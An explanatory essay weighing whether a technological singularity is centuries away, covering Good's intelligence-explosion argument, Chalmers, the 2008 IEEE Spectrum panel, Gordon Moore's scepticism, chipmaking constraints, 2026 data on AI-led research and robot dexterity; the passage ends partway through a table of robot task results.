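# Is a technological singularity centuries away? The argument from the complexity of human intelligence

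## The singularity and the claim that it is centuries away

A technological singularity is a period of change too fast and deep to foresee, caused by machines more intelligent than humans. The idea dates back to the 1950s and 1960s, and its best-known advocates expect it to happen in the first half of the twenty-first century. Some scientists and engineers reply that it is centuries away, if it comes at all. They argue that human ability includes more than intellect, and that the brain is too complex and too poorly understood to reproduce soon.

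The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which some quantity goes to infinity. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied it to history in 1958, when he recalled a talk with John von Neumann about technical progress so fast that human affairs could not go on as before. Later writers used the word in different senses. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who helped popularize it, defined it by superhuman intelligence. For the inventor Ray Kurzweil, it means the merging of human and artificial intelligence, according to The New Republic's profile *The Prophet*. Kurzweil's dialogue with the futurist Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, offers another sense, a horizon beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future. Because that horizon moves outward as people advance, a singularity in this sense need not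 have a date. The dispute over whether the singularity is centuries away is about machine intelligence, and it starts from an argument by the statistician I. J. Good.

### Good's argument

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

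The argument assumes that someone builds the first machine, and Good had a separate reason to expect this. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, since people already had an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that a machine with merely human intelligence would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one at all, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money. He had made a similar comparison in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he described the main problem as building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than that, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a small percentage more than the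 baby's.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument with explicit premises and identified the assumption it most depends on. This assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines is 10 per cent more capable than the last, fifty generations multiply ability more than a hundredfold. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail is a gain that halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. In that case, even an endless series of generations would raise ability by only about 21 per cent in total, and there would be no explosion.

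Good acknowledged in 1962 that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, but he thought it unlikely. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges that judgment in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), arguing that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. His objection does not depend on when human-level machines arrive. If he is right, they could arrive next year without an intelligence explosion following.

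### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the explosion

Forecasters often conflate three things that could happen at different times. Human-level AI is a machine that can do what people can do. Superintelligence, which Good called an ultraintelligent machine, is a machine that far surpasses people in all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones.

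Definitions of human-level intelligence and superintelligence vary, which affects the dates people predict. Chalmers counts a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He judges intelligence by behaviour alone, so a machine without consciousness could qualify. Neither he nor Good includes manual skill in the definition. A forecaster who also requires the machine to cook and lay bricks will give a later date for "human level", even if they agree with Chalmers and Good about everything else.

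Even if human-level AI arrives late, superintelligence could follow very soon afterwards. Good held this view when he considered the costs, and Chalmers allows "decades" for each further step but says that "years" would not be unreasonable. The explosion might also come before full human-level AI. Chalmers notes that it needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, and suggests programming ability. A machine that programs better than people could write a successor that programs better still. Whether its other abilities would also improve is a separate question, which he calls nontrivial.

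### The early dates

In 1962, Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965, he thought one would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. No such machine had appeared by either date.

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) forecast greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The critic Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. Vinge gave fixed dates so that his forecast could not keep being postponed, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed four possible routes: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent by itself, large computer networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement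 of the human intellect. A proof that nobody can build a thinking machine would leave at least the last route open.

Kurzweil's usual date for the singularity is later, around 2045, according to *The singularity*, an article on the site Press and Appearances. Chalmers reports that Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI by 2030, which puts about fifteen years between the two. Chalmers adds that the 2030 estimate depends on when engineers will be able to emulate a whole human brain, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He thought most neuroscientists would find the estimate overoptimistic. Kurzweil, the most prominent advocate of an early date, and the sceptics who say "centuries" both treat the brain as the thing to reproduce, but they disagree about how long that will take.

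### The 2008 panel

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, devoted much of an issue to the singularity. Glenn Zorpette's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, was scathing about hopes of living forever inside a computer. But he accepted that a machine could in principle reproduce everything the brain does, including consciousness, and called it a matter of time. Enthusiasts wanted this to happen within 25 years, he wrote, and a computer that became conscious 400 years from now would be no use to them. He used the 400 years as a figure of speech and did not base it on a calculation.

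Contributors to the issue disagreed widely. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticized the habit of extending exponential growth to its logical conclusion. Vinge still predicted a singularity by 2030, barring catastrophe, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks expected a gradual period rather than a single event.

The magazine also asked ten well-known figures, most of them from the computer industry, the same question and printed their answers in its special report *The Singularity* (2008). The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to believe in a coming singularity, and noted that the domed cities and jet-pack commuting confidently predicted in his childhood had never arrived. T. J. Rodgers, who founded the chip maker Cypress Semiconductor, did not believe in singularities either, and said that if there were such a thing, we would have seen it by now.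 That argument would count equally against anything that is going to happen for the first time.

Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and of a company that models the human neocortex, said that the singularity would never happen, but he was rejecting only runaway growth in intelligence. He expected machines more intelligent than humans, and thought they might come quickly. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always meets a limit because it uses up matter, energy and time exponentially. His view therefore belongs with Thorstad's and doesn't support the claim that superhuman machines are far away.

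On the other side, John Casti, who builds computer simulations of complex human systems, called the idea scientifically and philosophically sound and thought only the time frame was uncertain. He thought it would end the supremacy of *Homo sapiens*. Gordon Bell of Microsoft basically supported the idea but had trouble seeing the particular transitions that would bring it about. The social entrepreneur Jim Fruchterman found it plausible if it meant a major shift in the rate of technical change, and the investor Esther Dyson was interested in a singularity arising from biology. The software entrepreneur Eric Hahn called machine intelligence one of the great problems left in computer science, but thought better health and education for existing people would do more good. According to *The Singularity* (2008), a post on the blog Science Fiction Biology, only Casti, Hahn and Fruchterman expected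 the event within 70 years.

Three out of ten is weak support for the early dates, but ten celebrated people don't represent any profession, and they were not all dating the same event. Fruchterman's shift in the rate of change, for example, is a much smaller event than the end of human supremacy.

### "Never", "not for a long time" and "centuries"

The two remaining panellists come closest to the view that the singularity is centuries away. Gordon Moore, cofounder of Intel, did not think it likely "at least for a long time", and Douglas Hofstadter, who uses computers to model mental processes, doubted that it would come in the next couple of centuries.

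"Never", "not for a long time" and "not for two centuries" are different claims. "Never" requires an obstacle in principle, or at least one that no amount of work can remove. "Not for a long time" requires only present ignorance, and because it gives no date, only the singularity itself could refute it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues carefully for a claim of this sort in *The Singularity Is Far*. He does not claim to know of any fundamental barrier, but he thinks the lack of a known one counts for less the further ahead a forecast reaches. "Not for two centuries" is the boldest of the three in one respect, because it sets an earliest date and would be proved false by a singularity in 2090.

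"Centuries" can also be an upper limit. Chalmers defends the singularity argument, and his first premise is that human-level AI will come "before long", which he defines as within centuries. He chose the long period to make the premise easy to accept. He himself gave human-level AI a better than even chance before 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it by 2040. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) took the passage to mean that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone then alive, which turns Chalmers's upper limit into a lower one. The economist Robin Hanson, in *When Is "Soon"?*, contrasted Chalmers's very general claim with the scenario that he thought had inspired it, in which a single machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world.

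Showing that human-level AI is 200 years off would therefore refute Vinge and Kurzweil but not Chalmers's conclusion. Chalmers makes exceptions only for what he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of will, or a decision to prevent the work, and he does not count slow progress as one.

### Three premises

The case for centuries has three parts, though its supporters seldom set them out separately:

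1. Human ability is more than intellect, and a singularity would require the rest of it too.
2. To match human ability, engineers must first understand the brain or copy it.
3. That work will take centuries.

The second and third premises would be enough to establish the conclusion. The first, which Moore stressed, adds to the list of what engineers have to reproduce. It would no longer matter if robots had human manual skill. Nor would it matter if a machine with no body could design better machines than people do, because Good's loop depends on design, which is intellectual work. People would still have to build what such a machine designed, at least at first. Good imagined that the intelligent machines would later design robots, whose "brains" would be housed in the main machines. If the loop stalls because the machines can't do the manual work in laboratories or chip factories, the first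 premise becomes much stronger.

Good can be quoted for and against the second premise. He wrote that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of "the human brain or human thought or both". Yet he expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from experience, much as a child does, and he thought its designers might not need detailed knowledge of how meaning works because the network would largely handle it. Chalmers adds that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, which suggests that people might reach it by machine learning or artificial evolution. The premise would fail if a machine matched people in this way while its builders still could not explain the brain. It would look stronger if learning systems kept falling short on the same abilities and only findings from neuroscience improved them.

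Much of the 2008 issue's discussion of the brain's complexity is about consciousness, which the science writer John Horgan and the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi all regarded as very far from understood. This matters for uploading a mind, but much less for Good's argument, which needs a machine that designs well, whether or not it is conscious.

The third premise, which puts the timescale at centuries, is a claim about the rate of progress, and the rates proposed at the time implied shorter times. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally supposed, in which case the hardware might be ten orders of magnitude short. At one doubling every two years, that gap would close in about 66 years, though Vinge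 thought that in this case the doubling would stop and the singularity might never come. The Science Fiction Biology post quotes Gerry Rubin, who directed the mapping of the fruit fly's brain at the Janelia Farm laboratory, as calling the fly a 20-year problem and its solution one-fifth of the way to understanding the human mind. At a constant pace, the whole task would take one century. It would take several only if the work became harder as it went on, or if some part of it were out of reach of any method now known. Steady gains on the hard parts would count against the premise, as would a human-level machine before 2100.

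## Gordon Moore's doubt: does a singularity need more than intellect?

Gordon Moore suggested in IEEE Spectrum's special report *The Singularity* that a singularity would need more than intellect. He called himself a skeptic, though he said he did not know why he felt that way. He said the development of humans "involves a lot more than just the intellectual capability", since people can also manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies. Even if engineers made machines intellectually more capable than people, he did not see how the machines would overcome "that overall gap" and reach the same level of complexity.

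Moore gave no timescale beyond "at least for a long time", and he did not mention the brain. The complexity he had in mind was that of the whole human being, including the hands. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a later summary on Stanford's computer science site, changes his argument by having him say that a singularity is unlikely ever to occur because of the complexity with which the human brain operates. It also applies his words about intellectual capability to designing a machine that improves itself, although Moore was talking about what evolution had produced in humans and said nothing about self-improvement. Doubt about reproducing the brain bears directly on Good's argument, but doubt about reproducing hands is relevant only if an intelligence explosion requires them.

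### Moore's earlier remarks on artificial intelligence

Three years earlier, Engineer Live had asked Moore whether computer processing power would ever approach that of the human brain. The interview took place around the fortieth anniversary of Moore's law, his 1965 forecast of how many components manufacturers would fit on a chip. Moore answered that computers were going in the wrong direction for that. He said engineers had developed them to solve problems in a particular way, and all attempts at artificial intelligence had fallen short. He believed that to get real human intelligence, people would have to go back to how the brain works and take "a completely different approach".

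Moore told reporters in San Francisco in March 2005 that human intelligence works in a dramatically different way from a von Neumann computer. Such a computer holds both the program and the data in one memory, and its processor fetches and carries out one instruction at a time, as Brooks explains in *The End of Moore's Law*. Moore thought that the brain does a great deal in parallel and rather sloppily, but in a way well suited to its purpose. At the same meeting, he also predicted that replacing silicon would not be easy, according to *Moore says nanoelectronics face tough challenges* (2005).

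These remarks come close to the premise that engineers must understand the brain or copy it. But Moore gave no date, and he was talking about human intelligence as a whole. He told Engineer Live that if engineers took one part of it and kept advancing computers, they could probably succeed. Language was the part that intrigued him. A computer would have to tell "too" from "two" from context, and once it could recognize language, people could start having intelligent conversations with it.

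In September 1997, when Gibbs interviewed him for *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore had already bet that people would be able to converse with a computer certainly within 50 years and probably within 20. Earlier that year, he had read a newspaper article aloud to a system at Cambridge University that had not been trained on his voice or his American accent. It took about four times as long as he did, but he thought it did a pretty good job, and it used the context to work out which phrase fitted the sentence. He agreed with Gibbs that the remaining problem was more software than hardware, though he thought very capable hardware would give programmers other ways to solve it. Language models that can hold a conversation arrived a few years after the 20-year mark, well within the 50 years. Since Moore was not pessimistic about machine intellect, there is little reason to treat his concession in 2008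 as mere politeness.

Moore himself had helped create an obstacle to the "different approach" he asked for in 2005. Brooks argues that Moore's law locked the industry into the von Neumann design. Conventional chips improved so regularly that they soon overtook any unconventional machine, and software running on them could then imitate its new ideas. His examples are the Lisp Machine and the Connection Machine, which grew out of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, and Japan's fifth generation computer project. The one clear exception was the graphics processor, which chip makers developed because video games needed better pictures than ordinary processors could draw. Engineers now train most large neural networks on descendants of that chip, which perform many simple calculations at once. Part of the hardware change Moore asked for therefore came from games and owed little to the study of the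 brain.

### Why the author of Moore's law could doubt forecasts built on it

Moore's scepticism can look like a contradiction because many of the early dates for a singularity rely on Moore's law. Stanford's page describes Kurzweil's central argument as an extension of the exponential curve that technical growth has followed so far, with Moore's law as the main example. Vinge suggested in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that the roboticist Hans Moravec was the first to connect hardware trends with artificial intelligence numerically. In 1988, Moravec used an estimate of the brain's raw computing power and the rate at which computers were improving to project that hardware for roughly human performance would be available by 2010.

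Moore's own forecast was much narrower. According to Brooks, the graph he published in 1965 had four real data points, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components in the years 1962 to 1965. Moore assumed that the doubling would continue for ten more years, from about 60 components to about 60,000. In a public conversation transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), he told the engineer Carver Mead that he had done this because people thought integrated circuits were expensive, and he wanted to get across that they would make electronics cheap. He never expected the figure to be precise, but the industry achieved nine of the ten doublings.

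The doubling was also possible because a circuit element only has to distinguish yes from no. Brooks compares it to a pile of sand. Someone can halve the pile repeatedly and still see whether a pile is there. To fit twice as many components into the same area, engineers have to shrink each one to 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of its former length and width. Their equipment must become about 29 per cent more accurate each time, a moderate improvement that doubles the count because it applies in two dimensions. After 25 doublings, each component is about 5,800 times smaller in each direction, and more than 33 million times as many fit on the chip.

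That reasoning covers only things that still work when they get smaller. Moore excluded energy storage in the 1965 article, and Brooks explains that this is because storing a given amount of energy takes a certain number of atoms. Nobody has offered a similar mechanism that would double a robot's grip, or a neuroscientist's understanding of memory, every two years. A forecaster who uses Moore's law to date the singularity must also assume that enough hardware will produce intelligence, which Moore denied in 2005 for computers of the usual design.

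He also expected the doubling itself to stop. In *Gordon Moore Reflects on Chips, Cubicles and Fishing*, Ferguson (2007) reported him saying that exponential growth in any physical quantity comes to some kind of end, and that his law might end within 10 to 15 years. In 2015, he told Courtland, in *The Law That's Not a Law*, that progress in any technology eventually saturates, and gave the law another decade or so. The physicist Theodore Modis, whom Stanford's page cites, similarly argues that many quantities that seem to grow exponentially, such as world population, turn out to follow an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential one, so a good fit so far doesn't settle which curve a trend will follow.

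Moore's law could end, though, without making a singularity any less likely, because chips might already be powerful enough by then. Moore told Courtland that several billion transistors on a circuit would leave phenomenal room for creativity. He was also cautious about extending his law to other fields. When an audience member at the 2005 event asked about futurists who applied it to fields such as genetics, robotics and nanotechnology, Moore said he was happy to take credit for every use of it. When the questioner pressed him on whether the extension was valid, he said he could not comment because he had not made the plots himself.

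Moore's experience is also a reason to discount his 2008 doubt. He told Mead that he had never been able to see more than two or three generations of chips ahead, and that the barrier he saw there kept receding as engineers approached it. Mead remembered him saying, and Moore agreed he had said something like it, that engineers are far too optimistic in the short run but that in the long run technology evolves much further than they can see. Moore also told Engineer Live that when he was chief executive of Intel, an engineer came to him with a small home computer. The only use he and his colleagues could think of was storing recipes, although Moore had predicted home computers in 1965. "I don't see how" machines will do something is weak evidence from anyone, and it is weaker from Moore because his industry so often did things he had not seen how to do. *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*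 (2015) reports that he advised anyone who had made one successful prediction to avoid making another.

### What Moore conceded

In 2008, Moore allowed that engineers might build machines intellectually more capable than people. Good's argument starts from such a machine, and Vinge requires no more than Good does. Vinge writes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that without superhuman intelligence there would only be a glut of technical riches. The machines Moore described would therefore meet the requirement in both arguments, regardless of their manual dexterity.

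Moore could still be right if the singularity is defined more broadly. Gordon Bell, who answered the same question for IEEE Spectrum, described it as the point at which computing exceeds human knowledge in problem-solving and there is less need for humankind. Even if computers reasoned perfectly, people would still have to lay pipes and nurse the sick, so a singularity in Bell's sense depends at least partly on physical skill.

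Some scientists hold that intelligence itself depends on the body. In the 2008 issue, Brooks wrote that his early work on robotic insects had shown him the importance of coupling AI systems to bodies. The neurobiologist Steven Rose argued that because the human mind evolved inside a flesh-and-blood primate, it is not just a set of algorithms that engineers could move to another material. If an advanced intellect can develop only in a body, engineers will need capable robots before they can build Good's machine. But Moore did not argue this. He imagined machines that surpassed people intellectually but still lacked other human abilities, which would be impossible if intellect depended on those abilities.

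Moore's doubt is most useful when read as a point about speed. Even if machines became more intelligent than people, somebody would still have to make chips, run laboratories and put up buildings. This physical work might slow the machines' improvement so much that no intelligence explosion followed.

### Whether an intelligence explosion needs hands

Much of AI research takes place entirely on computers. Researchers write programs, run them, study the results and write better ones, and a machine without a body could do all of this. It could copy any improvement it found to every computer it had access to. Good's loop would then run in software on existing computers, without waiting for factories to build new ones.

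Chip design is also largely intellectual work. Moore told Gibbs in 1997 that Intel had worked hard on its design tools after the 386 processor, which had needed repeated revisions before it could be sold. At night, the engineers' workstations ran together as one huge parallel computer to work on big problems. Intel was already using computers to design better computers, with people directing the work.

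A good idea can also save physical work. In the conversation that Microprocessor Report transcribed, Moore described how Busicom, a Japanese company that wanted to build a family of calculators, had laid out thirteen complex circuits and was looking for someone to make the chips. Intel's engineering group was far too small for that. Ted Hoff, one of its engineers, saw that a single general-purpose processor with a couple of memory chips could run all the calculators. Intel made that processor, the 4004, as its first microprocessor and never had to make the thirteen circuits. A more intelligent designer might find many more such savings, and each would make physical work less of a limit.

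The same conversation also contains good evidence on the other side. When Moore analysed the growth of chips in 1975, he found three causes. Engineers were making components smaller, making larger chips as defects became rarer, and arranging components more cleverly to waste less space. By then they had eliminated nearly all the wasted space, so Moore expected only the first two causes to continue and lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. Cleverer arrangement was the only cause that designers could pursue entirely on paper, and it was the first to run out. The other two needed better equipment and purer materials as well as better ideas.

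Physical problems also surprised the designers. At Fairchild, where Moore worked before Intel, he found that silicon wafers wider than three-quarters of an inch yielded no usable transistors. Intel's memory chips later began making errors that the engineers couldn't reproduce. They traced the errors to residual radioactivity in the packaging by experimenting on another kind of chip, which had failed as a memory because it was so sensitive to stray particles. A superhuman intellect might have suspected the packaging sooner, but somebody would still have had to test the suspicion on real chips.

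Chip factories are also expensive. In 2005, Moore put the cost of a new one at $3 billion. Ten years later, he told Courtland that Intel had started with $3 million in total capital, and that he did not think this would now pay for installing even one tool. Only a few companies in the world were still investing in the most advanced factories, so a machine that designed a much better chip would still have to wait for one of them to make it.

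The machine would not need hands of its own, because people could carry out the physical work on its instructions. But that work would still take time, whoever did it. If each generation of chips took one year to design and another to manufacture and test, a machine that designed instantly would double the pace. Greater intelligence could not raise the pace further unless manufacture or testing also became faster. If the physical steps took only a tenth of the two years, faster design could make the pace at most ten times as fast.

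Moore's doubt applies most strongly to an explosion in which every step needs new hardware. It applies much less to one driven by better programs on existing computers, though that kind has physical limits too. Experiments on large models take time and electricity even when they require no manual work, and at some point better programs could get nothing more out of the same computers. The two sides would mainly have to settle how far software alone could go before that point, and neither Moore nor Good gives an estimate in his argument.

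### The evidence from AI research in 2026

Some measurements of the software loop now exist. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an index of how much of its own AI research its models lead. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic produced the ratings itself and has a commercial interest in the result, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But it also reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, which is less flattering to its models.

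These two findings are compatible. If research were a fixed amount of work done in sequence, and machines took over 26 per cent of it and did it instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so the whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, machines would have to take over at least half the work. This model is crude, because the share of work a machine leads is not the same as the share of time it saves, and machines can also do research that nobody would otherwise have done. But it explains how automation can spread quickly through a laboratory without progress speeding up as much.

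Cunningham and colleagues, also in September 2026, described the feedback loops as "not currently strong enough". This is evidence against the view that an explosion has already begun. It supports Moore less, because Anthropic measured AI research, most of which needs no manual skill. Human supervision, tasks that the models still do badly and the supply of chips could all be limiting the feedback, and only the supply of chips involves the physical work that his argument needs. The evidence would favour him if machines came to lead nearly all the research and progress still went only as fast as factories delivered new hardware.

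### Definitions that count physical skill

Brooks, unlike Good and Chalmers, includes physical skill in his definition. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, he listed four capabilities that any true artificial general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. By this standard, a program that proved new theorems and wrote better programs than any human would not qualify if it couldn't do manual tasks such as tying a shoelace.

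An image that Vinge borrowed from Robin Hanson in the same issue shows how this standard differs from Good's. The tasks that only people can do were once a continent, but the water rose as machines learned more of them, and only an archipelago is left. In these terms, Moore expects the island of bodily skill to stay dry for a long time, and Brooks would not say that machines have reached human level until the water covers that island too. Good's intelligence explosion requires only that machines learn to design intelligent machines, which could happen before they can do the work of plumbers and surgeons.

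Even by the stricter standard, Brooks did not predict a wait of centuries. He thought a machine with all four capabilities might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected that truly intelligent machines would not arrive before 2030. Moore could not see machines acquiring hands, but Brooks saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have agile legs and dexterous arms and hands by the middle of this century.

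## Robot hands: how far machines are from human dexterity

Moore used the human hand as his example of what machines lack, and roboticists have found hands very hard to reproduce. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks traces the work back to Heinrich Ernst, who by 1961 had connected a mechanical arm and hand to a computer at MIT and used it to stack blocks. Engineers have worked ever since on dexterity, the skilled handling of objects with hands guided by sight and touch. By 2026 robots could fold shirts and make espresso, but they still fell short of the manual skill of a 6-year-old, the standard Brooks set in 2008.

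### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. The observation that tasks easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, is now known as Moravec's paradox. For a robot that plays chess against grandmasters, for example, moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves.

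Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. About a billion years of natural selection shaped the parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement, which work mostly without our noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, so selection has had little time to improve it and people still find it difficult. On this account, the effort a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer, and how long the skill has been evolving is a better one. The explanation also fits the clever but clumsy machines that Moore imagined.

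In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputed both the paradox and its explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He points out that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for machines. People who cite the paradox look only at tasks that interest AI researchers, which leaves out tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. The remaining tasks would show the pattern even if there were no law behind it. Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities that underlie it.

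Narayanan's argument weakens the paradox as a general law, but the evidence that hands are difficult comes from six decades of attempts and doesn't depend on such a law. His example of computer vision matters more for the claim that the work will take centuries. Vision was a standard illustration of the paradox until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough were already available when Moravec published his book, and engineers only had to start running them on graphics processors. A long record of failure is therefore good evidence that a problem is hard, but weak evidence of how much longer it will remain unsolved.

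### Brooks's four requirements after eighteen years

Machines now largely have one of Brooks's four capabilities, the object recognition of a 2-year-old, and some robots can act on an instruction such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". Language models have much better language skills than a 4-year-old, and Brooks himself writes that they are more proficient than people had expected to see soon. It is harder to judge whether machines have the social understanding of an 8-year-old, because a program that writes sensibly about people's feelings might still be unable to get along with people in a household.

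Machines lack the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks at Robust.AI, has proposed a robot Olympics of fifteen tasks that any 8-year-old can do. In one, the robot has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and do up at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. Brooks adds that anyone who reads the list can easily think of another fifteen or thirty tasks that have little in common with Holson's. A robot that learned all of Holson's tasks through practice would still have to handle the others.

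### The hand and its sense of touch

Most robots don't have humanlike hands. The most common robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which engineers developed in the mid-1960s. It has two fingers that move together and apart, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Many warehouse robots use suction cups instead, and companies have changed their packaging to suit them. Laboratories have built many hands with jointed fingers, but according to Brooks nobody has made the fingers robust, strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

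The number of joints is one difficulty. A gripper only opens and closes, so a program can control it with a single number. A human hand has several joints in each finger, and they have to work together. If each joint could take ten positions, a gripper would have ten postures, and a hand with fifteen joints would have a quadrillion (10^15). Each extra joint also needs something to drive it, which takes up space and can break.

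Touch is a bigger difficulty. Roland Johansson of Umeå University in Sweden found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond mainly when pressure changes, and others respond for as long as it lasts. Both groups include receptors that cover a tiny patch of skin and receptors that cover a much larger one. One kind picks up the faint vibrations of an object that is just starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension.

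Brooks uses two videos from Johansson's laboratory to show what happens without some of this information. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, her fingertips have been numbed with an anaesthetic, and she fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles as she turns it round, and takes four times as long. The videos show only one person doing one task, which she had learned to do with touch, and she had no time to learn another way. She still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand, so the videos are better evidence that people need touch to work quickly than that the task is impossible without it.

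Sight alone is not enough for gripping an object, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose two fingertips hold a glass by its sides, each pressing with a force N. Friction at each fingertip can support at most μN, where μ is lower for more slippery surfaces. The glass stays up only if 2μN is at least its weight. A 200-gram glass weighs about 2 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each fingertip has to press with at least 2 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, each has to press with at least 4, and pressing much harder than that might break it. A camera can show the glass and the fingers, but it doesn't measure N, and it gives only hints about μ. Johansson found that people estimate the force they will need from what an object seems to be made of, and quickly adapt if they are wrong.

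Robots also have very little touch data to learn from. Language models learned from text that people had already written for each other. People have long recorded and sent speech, pictures and writing, but as Brooks points out, they have never developed a way to do this with touch. Roboticists usually have to make their own data by operating robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained a model at the robotics company Physical Intelligence on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 20,000 hours is a year's work for ten people, at 2,000 hours each. The robots in their experiments supplied camera images and the positions of joints and grippers, but no measurements from skin.

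### How robots learn to handle objects

Their model is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. Engineers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, which can, for example, answer questions about a photograph. They then train it further to control a robot.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company, with about 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Its inputs include views from up to four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction in words. It produces 50 movement commands at a time, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new set based on more recent images. A second network can generate pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later,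 which helps when an instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't say how to grasp the handle.

Training begins with demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network to assign a high probability to the person's movements, given the same images and instruction. For example, a small experiment in *LA4VLA* (2026) used one arm with a gripper, two cameras and 100 demonstrations for each of three tasks that a 6-year-old could do after being asked once. The tasks were pressing one of four buttons, putting a book in one of three places on a shelf, and setting a drink down in one of nine squares.

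Imitation alone has two weaknesses. A robot that learns by copying a person who operates it remotely can at best match that person. Small errors also build up, and once the arm has drifted into a position that none of the demonstrations covered, the network has no example to copy.

Amin and colleagues therefore added practice. The robot attempts the task many times, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes an expert takes over to correct a mistake. A second network learns from these records to estimate how many steps remain before the robot succeeds. Suppose it estimates that 1,000 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates 920. The robot has progressed by 80 steps instead of 50, so those movements were 30 steps better than expected. During training, movements that score above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative", and the model learns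 from both. When the robot works on its own, its instructions include the word "positive", which steers it towards the better movements.

The 2026 model extends this idea. Its training data was labeled for speed, quality and mistakes, so it could learn from failed attempts without copying them. The data also included videos filmed from the point of view of people doing tasks. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a robot policy that improves while in use. The network's parameters stay fixed, but its input includes a record of its earlier attempts and their results, so it can adjust much as a person does after failing to open an unfamiliar lock. This method raised success rates in simulated and real experiments.

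### Results from 2025 and 2026

Amin and colleagues tested their method on a robot with two arms, each ending in a parallel-jaw gripper. Every task had a time limit, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

| Task | Time limit | Success rate after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Take a T-shirt or shorts from a basket, fold and stack | 200 seconds | Above 90% |
| Fold and stack a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Below 90% |
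| Make and serve a double espresso | 200 seconds | Above 90% |
| Fold, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 seconds | About 90% for folding and for labelling |
| Fold one particular T-shirt, collar up | 200 seconds | 97% |

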